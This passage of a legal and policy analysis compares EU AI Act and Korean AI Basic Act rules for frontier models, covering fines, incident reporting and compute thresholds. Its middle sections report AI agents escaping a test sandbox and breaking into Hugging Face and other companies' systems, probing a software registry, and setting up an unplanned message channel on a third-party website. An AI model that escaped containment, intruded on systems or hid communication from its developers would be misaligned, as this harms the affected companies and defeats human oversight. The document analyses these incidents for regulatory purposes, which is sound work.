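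- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the fixed amount is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers.

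The Commission can fine a provider without showing that its model is dangerous. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can do so if the provider refuses a request for information, gives a misleading answer or blocks an evaluation. A failure to reply is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, which takes months of technical work to establish.

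What an evaluation can examine depends partly on procedural rules the Commission has drafted. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft covers source code, model weights (the parameters) and the infrastructure the model runs on. Evaluators with access to the weights could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do, whereas testers who can only send it questions must first find a way around the refusals.

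The AI Office also opened three channels for outsiders, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026): a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for companies that build on somebody else's model. If the developer of the model behind the hospital's note-drafting program withheld the documentation it owes, the firm that built the program could report it through the third channel. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, support the Office.

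### Thirty-eight people for AI safety

In late July the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. Its AI safety team had 38 and its regulation and compliance team had 34, a Commission official told Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. If systemic-risk models come from 5 to 15 companies, as the drafters of the Code of Practice expected, the safety team has about three to eight people per company. They may have to read and check several Model Reports a year from each company and run their own tests.

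The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, which is more than the whole Office had in July.

Given the shortage, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. SaferAI was one of the organizations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet also expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Acting early carried a clear political risk, however. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused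 the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Touzet did not want regulators to wait for an incident, but one had just happened. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. They broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

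Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

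How the EU found out was also disputed. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business news report, quotes Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both providers had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

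The officials are probably right that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, since they were in a position to know and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says so. The officials gave no date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. "Before they become public" must refer to OpenAI's own announcement, because Hugging Face had already published its account by then.

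Benifei's complaint still has force if read as being about the AI Office's dependence on companies for information. The Office did not detect the intrusion, and what it learned came from the company responsible. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* makes the same point about the public, which knew almost nothing beyond what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

In a second case, independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents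 used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The Act's definition leaves room for that reading. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The agents' use of a stranger's website does not fit easily into any of these categories. But a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about it regardless of the damage, because the agents set up a means of communication that their developer did not plan.

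### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models not yet placed on the market. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside this exemption, but the provision does not address a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox and did not. MLex (2026) reports that the incidents led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the law should change to cover the testing phase.

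In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters calls the break-in the most consequential AI security incident to date but concludes, on a narrow reading of the Act, that it likely falls outside the reporting rules because they exempt testing before release. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly make the incident reportable. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to gather data from Hugging Face's servers.

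Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reach the opposite conclusion about this incident but warn that future ones may escape the reporting duty. The argument for reporting is much stronger because, as the Digital SME Alliance points out, OpenAI had already released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was selling it in Europe. The exemption covers work on a model before its release. It is hard to see why it should cover a model that thousands of European customers are using merely because this copy was running in a laboratory.

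Article 55 can also be read as supporting a narrow exemption. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would have no effect if the exemption covered everything that happens at that stage. But the word could refer only to the development of models that do reach the market, and so cover risks such as a flaw that arises in training and surfaces in a product. Both readings are possible, and only the Court of Justice can settle which is correct.

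The duty to report probably covered the Hugging Face incident because GPT-5.6 Sol had been released, but it might not cover an incident that involved only unreleased models. This is an awkward gap in a law about the most advanced models, because a developer's most capable model is usually one it has not released. The gap is also hard to reconcile with Stan's account that the new powers let the Commission evaluate models before release. The Commission cannot close the gap alone, because its delegated powers do not let it change the Act's scope.

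### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the letters, each titled "Simple request for information", the Office assumed that providers had used the preceding year to check whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, to draft their documentation, and to sign the Code or find another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

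Virkkunen described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside security recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models and left out others with whom it had been in close contact for months.

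Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters. According to Euractiv, that figure refers to the Commission's questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. The Commission sent its safety questions to a smaller group.

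If a company does not answer, the Commission sends a second request, and it can fine the company for ignoring that one too. A provider can therefore gain a few weeks without being fined. But the letters create a written record, and a provider that has described its security to the Commission will find it hard to give a different account after a theft.

In October the Commission linked its questions to the break-ins. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient, according to the summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen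 told a summit in Dublin that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

She had listed those subjects in August, so the October news may have revealed who received the earlier letters rather than a new round. Either way, the choice of subjects was shrewd. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Questions about security and monitoring do not depend on the answer. Whatever happened in a sandbox in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systemic-risk models in Europe and must explain to the Commission how they protect them.

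By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Korea's draft Notice

On 24 August, the same day the AI Office sent letters, the software industry's lobby group BSA sent MSIT its comments on the draft Notice. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act leaves the method of compliance to the Notice, which would bind companies, unlike MSIT's existing guidelines. Business Software Alliance's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) quotes the draft's main provisions in English and objects to most of them.

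The Korean draft counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning" toward the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company may leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to improving the AI's capabilities. BSA rightly complains that the draft does not define this phrase. If a developer generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Under the Korean draft, the developer could argue that the 90 rejected samples contributed nothing, while MSIT could reply that the developer needed them to select the best ten. For a company near the threshold, the answer might determine whether Article 32 applies.

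A company that makes a "substantial modification" to an AI takes on all the duties of Article 32 if the modified AI meets the article's conditions. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the conditions on technology and risk also hold, the second company becomes responsible and the first has no duties under Article 32. In the EU, the original developer would remain the only provider, because the modification used well under 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute.

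BSA points out that the second company has probably never seen the original training data, test results or known weaknesses, yet must assess risks over the AI's entire life cycle. It wants to limit such a company's duties to the risks created by its own changes. That would be fairer to the company, but because the original developer is below the threshold, nobody would have to assess the risks already in the original model. A better remedy would be to make the original developer share what it knows, as the AI Act does by requiring documentation for downstream companies.

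BSA also repeats its request that the duties apply to models instead of systems. It overstates the draft's reach when it writes that any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP falls under Article 32. The AI must also meet the two further conditions, which BSA lists in the same letter.

The draft defines risk by the likelihood of an infringement of someone's life, body or fundamental rights and the potential severity of the harm. An AI-related safety incident is a case in which, because of a malfunction or similar cause, such a risk "is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises.

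On a close reading, the word "serious" applies only to public safety, so any realized risk to a person's fundamental rights would count, however slight. Korea's constitution protects privacy, property, free expression, equality and the choice of occupation, among other rights, so a chatbot that revealed one user's address might have caused a reportable incident. BSA warns that companies would send MSIT so many trivial reports that the grave ones would be hard to find. It also thinks that companies might assess fewer risks to have less to report. The first warning is convincing, but the second is less so because under the draft's definition a risk exists whether or not the company has assessed it.

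BSA proposes a list of specific harms, such as death, serious injury and major property damage, and cites the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as a model of precision. But the EU's definition includes violations of fundamental rights, which BSA's examples leave out. Under BSA's approach, a system that secretly rejected a million loan applicants because of their sex might never have to be reported, even though the draft is meant for AI that could affect basic rights widely and seriously. Adding "serious" to the first half of the Korean definition would exclude the leaked address but still cover the rejected loan applicants.

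The word "malfunction" also may not cover deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the model has worked as it should, and it is unclear whether the misuse would count as "a similar cause". The answer would matter a great deal because such misuse is one of the main reasons to regulate these models.

A company must report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must report on its initial response within 7 days of that first report, and on the results within 15 days of the first report. The last report must explain the cause, the scale of the harm, how the company removed the remaining risk and how it will prevent a repetition.

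BSA calls the 24-hour limit out of step with the EU and California. California allows 15 days in most cases but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For the EU, BSA cites Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days but concerns high-risk systems. The Code of Practice is a closer comparison, with deadlines of 2 or 5 days for serious cyber incidents. Korea's first deadline would still be shorter, but only by a few days.

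The 15-day deadline for the final report is a more serious problem. That may not be enough time to find out why a large model behaved as it did, and a rushed company may report a plausible cause instead of the true one. BSA would replace the deadline with "as soon as practicable", but that could let a reluctant company delay for months. MSIT could instead keep the deadline and let companies supplement an incomplete report.

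BSA also wants the reporting period to start only when a company has confirmed an incident. This would weaken the rule, because a company decides for itself how fast to investigate, and an early warning is most useful while the facts are still uncertain. BSA's request that MSIT state who must report is sound. If a bank's customer-service assistant fails, the developer of the underlying model may not know until the bank tells it.

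### Fines and grace periods

The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. Article 43 lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and ignoring the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. Breaching Article 32 is not one of them, so if a developer never assessed the risks of its high-performance AI, the minister would have to learn of it, investigate and issue an order, and could fine the developer only if it disobeyed.

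| | EU, systemic-risk models | Korea, high-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duties began | 2 August 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| First possible fines | 2 August 2026 | Generally not before 22 January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
| Breach of a safety duty | Finable directly | Finable only after the company ignores an order |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall of the model | Order to halt or correct the violation |

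Both jurisdictions gave companies at least a year to adjust. Korea's grace period covers most investigations as well as fines. An Article 32 fine requires an order, and an order requires an investigation, so the grace period suspends the whole sequence.

The Korean fine can hardly deter a company able to train such a system. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million in 2024, more than 3,000 times the maximum fine. A large developer would be more likely to notice an order to halt a violation, which could cost it much more than the fine if it kept a product off the Korean market, or publicity, which might cost more still.

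### A law under review

BSA's first request to MSIT was to wait. In March 2026 the ministry had launched an AI Basic Act Improvement Working Group, whose members include BSA and come from universities, industry associations and civil society. MSIT said in its announcement that earlier consultations had produced a "wide range of opinions", some calling for more discussion or for changes to the Act and the decree.

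BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion for Article 32, whether the article's duties should attach to models or systems, and who should bear them. The draft Notice already contains an answer to each question. If MSIT finalized it and then changed the law, companies would have prepared documents and procedures for rules that no longer existed.

This is a reasonable argument about sequence, though little was at stake in the short run. MSIT believed in January that no system met the three conditions, so few companies had much to prepare and a delay would have done the public little harm. Delay would matter if a system qualified in the meantime, because the Act requires the developer to respond to incidents but only the Notice would set the deadlines for reporting them. BSA's request is also odd, because it complained in December 2025 that companies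 did not understand their duties and then, eight months later, asked MSIT to postpone the document that would specify them.

The question about compute could lead to a narrower or a broader rule. Industry members can repeat their argument that compute is a poor measure of risk and ask for a narrower rule. Civil society groups, which thought the scope too narrow from the start, can now cite Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Members might agree that the criterion is faulty but still be unable to agree on a replacement.

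At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that the Act's reliance on the word "provide" also leaves companies that use their own AI internally in an uncertain position, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). For example, a lender that builds an AI to screen loan applications could claim that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so owes them no notice. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say the reading was correct. The same wording could also matter for Article 32. A developer that had not released its most powerful model might say that it provided the model to no one, which is similar to the argument over testing in the EU.

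Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, raised the related problem of AI agents that act in several quick steps. He wanted companies to keep records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident, and he wanted responsibility divided more clearly between developers and operators. But he asked for an assessment of the economic and social effects before lawmakers added new rules.

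On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the Korean government, adopted principles for all future AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in about 29 months, members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or their decrees before proposing new laws. Defense and national security are an exception, because the AI Basic Act does not cover them.

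The committee wants to clarify existing standards for companies before adding duties. It allows for fast legislation if the misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle.

The decision did not mention Article 32 or the draft Notice, but it makes a separate Korean law for frontier AI, like California's, look improbable. Clearer definitions of "substantial modification" or "safety incident" are more likely, since they would fit the principles well. The government could lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP by amending the decree without the Assembly, but this would impose duties on companies that have none today. Supporters of a lower threshold would probably have to show that the danger had already become real, and they could cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. MSIT had not announced a final version of the Notice by early December.

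## The same models under EU and Korean law

A developer that sells AI in both the EU and Korea has to apply two different tests to every large model it trains. The five cases below show how much the results can differ. Unless stated otherwise, the developer is an imaginary American company with customers in both places, and its models generate text and are large enough to count as general-purpose.

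### A frontier model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU test has one step, which is to compare the model's training compute with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This model used four times that amount, so the AI Act presumes that it is among the most advanced models. The developer, as its provider, must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models. Even if the compute estimate were wrong by the permitted 30%, the model would still be above the threshold.

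The developer can contest the classification if the model lags well behind its rivals, and such disputes may become common. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led its drafting warned that the threshold "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models" and asked for a fast, reliable way to contest it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that wins must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, such as when an update makes the model much more capable.

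In Korea, the model reaches only 40% of the threshold, so nobody has duties under Article 32, however capable the model is. The rules on labeling and high-impact AI can still apply to products built on it. If MSIT lowered the threshold enough for the model to reach it, Article 32 would apply only if the model also met the conditions on technology and risk.

The Korean threshold applies to a system, and it is unclear how to count compute when a system contains more than one model. Suppose the developer sells an assistant that sends each question to one of two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The system passes the threshold if the two models' compute is added together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but not if each model is counted separately. The decree's wording fits both readings. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the EU, where the threshold of 10^25 applies to each model separately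 and both models are far above it.

### A frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP

EU law treats this model much like the smaller one. The Act has no third tier, so the developer has the same four duties, although the Code calls for closer scrutiny where the risks are greater. Because the model is at 20 times the threshold, the developer would need very poor test results to support an argument that it is unremarkable.

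In Korea, the model meets the compute condition, so the Article 32 duties apply if it also meets the conditions on technology and risk. The duties fall on the developer, not on companies that merely use the model in their services. If the developer is unsure whether the duties apply, it has no formal way to ask MSIT for a ruling.

A model could also drop out of Article 32 over time as better methods appear, even if millions of people still use it. It is unclear who would decide that this had happened, and a developer could conclude that its duties had ended and stop sending reports. In the EU, only a decision by the Commission can remove a model from the category and end the provider's duties.

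### A small model distilled from a larger one

Suppose the developer uses a teacher model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, to write training text for a much smaller student. The student has 20 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, of which the teacher wrote 2 trillion. Training the student takes

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The EU leaves out the compute that trained the teacher but counts the compute the teacher used to write the text, unless the text is public. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters, writing 2 trillion tokens takes

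2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold, so the developer has only the duties for ordinary general-purpose models.

Text that the developer discards also counts. If the developer kept only one in 12 of the teacher's answers, generating all of them would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold.

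How the developer builds the student can matter even more. The developer can train the student from scratch on the teacher's text, or remove parameters from the teacher and train what remains. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that starts from existing parameters must count the compute used to train them. The second student's total therefore seems to include all 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, while the first student's does not. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk when the two students are equally capable.

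The guidelines are also unclear about companies that distill their own models. They list distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and the next, and they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the student could count as a version of its systemic-risk teacher. But the rule that excludes the teacher's training compute applies even if teacher and student are the same model, which suggests the opposite. If a competitor distilled the teacher, the student would clearly be a separate model. Either way, the Commission could designate the student for its capabilities or reach, and the duties would begin when the Commission informed the provider.

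The student is probably outside Article 32 in Korea too, though the draft Notice leaves some doubt. It counts "any training-related computation" that contributes substantially to an AI's capabilities, and the teacher's training contributed to the student's. Read literally, this would put a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP above the 10^26 threshold, making the Korean count stricter than the EU's. MSIT is very unlikely to have intended that, because developers also train on public web pages written by AI models and cannot trace the compute behind those pages. An express exclusion like the EU's would remove the doubt. Without the teacher's compute, the student is far below the threshold, and MSIT has no power to designate it.

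### A firm that heavily fine-tunes another company's model

Suppose a firm takes the model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25. That is more than a third of the original compute, so in the EU the firm becomes the provider of the modified model and has systemic-risk duties of its own. The original developer remains responsible for the original. In Korea, the total of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold, so neither company has duties under Article 32.

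Suppose the firm does the same amount of training on a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This adds only 7.5% to the original compute, so the firm does not become a provider in the EU. In Korea, the modified system is above the threshold, and under the draft Notice the firm takes on the Article 32 duties if its modification is "substantial" and the conditions on technology and risk are met. In the first situation, the same amount of training brought the firm under EU regulation but not Korean regulation.

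The European Commission describes the EU's one-third threshold as an "indicative criterion". The broader test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A firm that removed a model's refusals would use a tiny fraction of the original compute, but it could hardly deny that it had changed the systemic risk. The Commission could try to hold the firm responsible for that reason, although its guidelines give no such example.

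The one-third fraction also leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more, the total is above 10^25. The firm used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the original developer did not build the modified model. If the Commission applies the fraction as written, nobody has the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

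Sometimes it is unclear which company modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them access to its parameters. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor, so the original developer could count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training data.

### A powerful model used only inside the company that built it

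This case arose in practice in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had released one of the models involved, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš (2026), *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Companies routinely use models before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Staff can use such a model to write software, review contracts or, most worryingly, help build its successor.

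The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers these models. Pistillo's most persuasive argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and this includes supplying a system for the company's own use.
2. Staff rarely work with a bare model. They use it through a coding agent or a chat tool, which is an AI system.
3. Under Recital 97, once a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
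4. The duties for models then apply.

Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission reads the two sentences together as limiting the exemption to models without systemic risk.

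The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe would arguably qualify. Pistillo adds that excluding such a model would be perverse, because the Act could then cover a company's modest internal tools but exempt its most capable one.

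A serious objection to applying the Act to internal systems is that its article on scope mentions only placing general-purpose models on the market. The extension to internal systems comes from Recital 97, and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. Pistillo himself relies on this limit to reject a broad research exemption based on another recital, so an opponent could use it against him. He can answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, and a court might accept that.

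The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If internal use counts as placing on the market, this exclusion ends when staff start using the model. If it does not, a model that the company never releases could stay excluded forever. The definition is compatible with both readings, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether internal use counts.

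The Act also has two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, and Pistillo argues that it ends when internal use begins. The other covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. He reads this narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which regulates small experiments under controlled conditions less strictly than research aimed at products. On his reading, the exemption would cover a model trained with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it, but not one that improves the training of future products. The comparison helps to separate research by its purpose but is less useful on scale because, as Pistillo concedes, a purely scientific project can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider is.

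Geography may be the biggest obstacle to applying the Act. It covers a system supplied for a company's own use "in the Union", so it may not apply to a model that only engineers in San Francisco use. It could apply if the company gave staff in a European office access to the model, or if that office used its output.

The argument for coverage is therefore good for a systemic-risk model that European staff use in their daily work, and much weaker for one that never leaves a laboratory in the United States. The developer would be responsible in either case. For OpenAI's internal research model, much depends on whether staff were already using it for other work or still only testing it when it broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

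Korean law gives less guidance. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Basic Act applies to businesses that "develop and provide AI" and to businesses whose products or services incorporate it. A company that uses all its AI only internally fits neither description. But a company able to train a model with 10^26 FLOP probably sells other AI, so it is already a regulated business. Article 32 then arguably covers each of its systems above the threshold, released or not, especially since the duties begin at the design stage. The opposing argument is that the company is regulated only for the AI it provides.

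The second argument is stronger for a foreign developer, because the Act applies to AI abroad only if it affects users or the market in Korea. An internal model in California would normally affect neither, unless it broke into a Korean company's systems. Cooley lists an exception for national security but mentions no rule that includes or excludes internal use. Until MSIT or a court decides, Article 32 probably doesn't cover a purely internal model abroad, but it is unclear whether it covers one at a Korean company.

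### The main differences and overlaps

| | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Object regulated | General-purpose AI model | AI system |
| Named concept | Systemic risk | No equivalent; commonly called high-performance AI |
| Role of compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, raises a presumption that the provider must rebut | At least 10^26 FLOP, necessary but not sufficient |
| Other criteria | Capabilities and reach | Most advanced technology, and broad and serious effects |
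| Designation below the threshold | Yes, by the Commission | No |
| Duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents, report results to the minister |
| Incident deadlines | Code of Practice: first report in 2 to 15 days, final report within 60 days of resolution | Draft Notice: first report in 24 hours, final report 15 days later |
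| Sanctions | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; recall of the model | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order; order to halt |

The most important difference between EU and Korean law is how they treat models whose danger is unknown. In the EU, the duties apply despite the uncertainty, while in Korea a developer can treat it as a reason not to comply. The EU will therefore tend to regulate some models that are harmless, while some dangerous models will tend to escape regulation in Korea. The European Commission's power to designate models increases this difference.

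The difference in incident deadlines is also larger than it first appears. Besides the two-day and five-day limits for disrupted infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches, the European Commission's text of the Code gives a signatory ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights law. The signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. If a model contributed to a death and the developer needed three months to find out why, the EU would receive the first report later than Korea, but the final report could include the cause. Under the Korean draft, the developer would have to submit its final report after about two weeks, before it knew the cause.

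Despite these differences, a developer could use much of the same work to comply with both laws. Both require it to assess and reduce risks and to prepare for incidents throughout the life of the model or system, though the EU duties start at the main training run and the Korean ones at the design stage. A company that had followed the Code would already have most of what Article 32 requires, but it would still have to send its results to the Korean minister and report incidents faster.

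Both laws also cover foreign companies, but they differ on who needs a local representative. A foreign provider of a systemic-risk model, whatever the provider's size, must appoint one in the EU before placing the model on the market. Korea requires one only from companies that have no Korean office and meet at least one of three thresholds, which Cooley lists as total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $681 million), AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily users in Korea. A small foreign laboratory with a very large model could therefore be subject to the Article 32 duties without having to appoint a representative in Korea.

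### Did Korea copy the EU?

Commentators often call South Korea's AI Basic Act the second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, as Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, does in his IAPP analysis. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, sees some EU influence in the Act's classification of AI by risk and in its rules on human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds common elements, but notes that Korea bans no AI practices and sets much lower fines than the EU.

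Korea's Act as a whole had influences besides the EU. Sun Gyoo Kang finds articles in it that resemble both the EU's AI Act and Canada's failed bill. ITIF emphasizes that Korea combined national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in a single law, a feature it did not take from the EU. Park's view that Korea started from the EU's model and made it less strict fits this evidence well.

It fits Article 32 less well. Min reports that many observers abroad expected the draft decree to follow the EU's risk-based approach, and that it did not. MSIT cited the American figure of 10^26 when it explained the threshold. Korea also left out the distinctive features of the EU's rules, namely the term "systemic risk", the presumption and the power to designate.

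But the American influence is mostly limited to the number. President Biden's executive order required companies to report to the government, but unlike Article 32, it did not impose a general duty to reduce risks throughout a system's life. Korea's duties are closer to those in the AI Act and to the promises companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Its risk condition comes mostly from its own definition of high-impact AI. This mixture fits MSIT's stated aim, reported by Chambers, of balancing global regulatory trends against the realities of Korea's AI industry.

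EU influence may still grow. In August 2026, Choi told 이 and 남 (*EU AI법 집행 본격화*, 2026) that the government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when it revises the AI Basic Act. He named the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI, but not Article 32.
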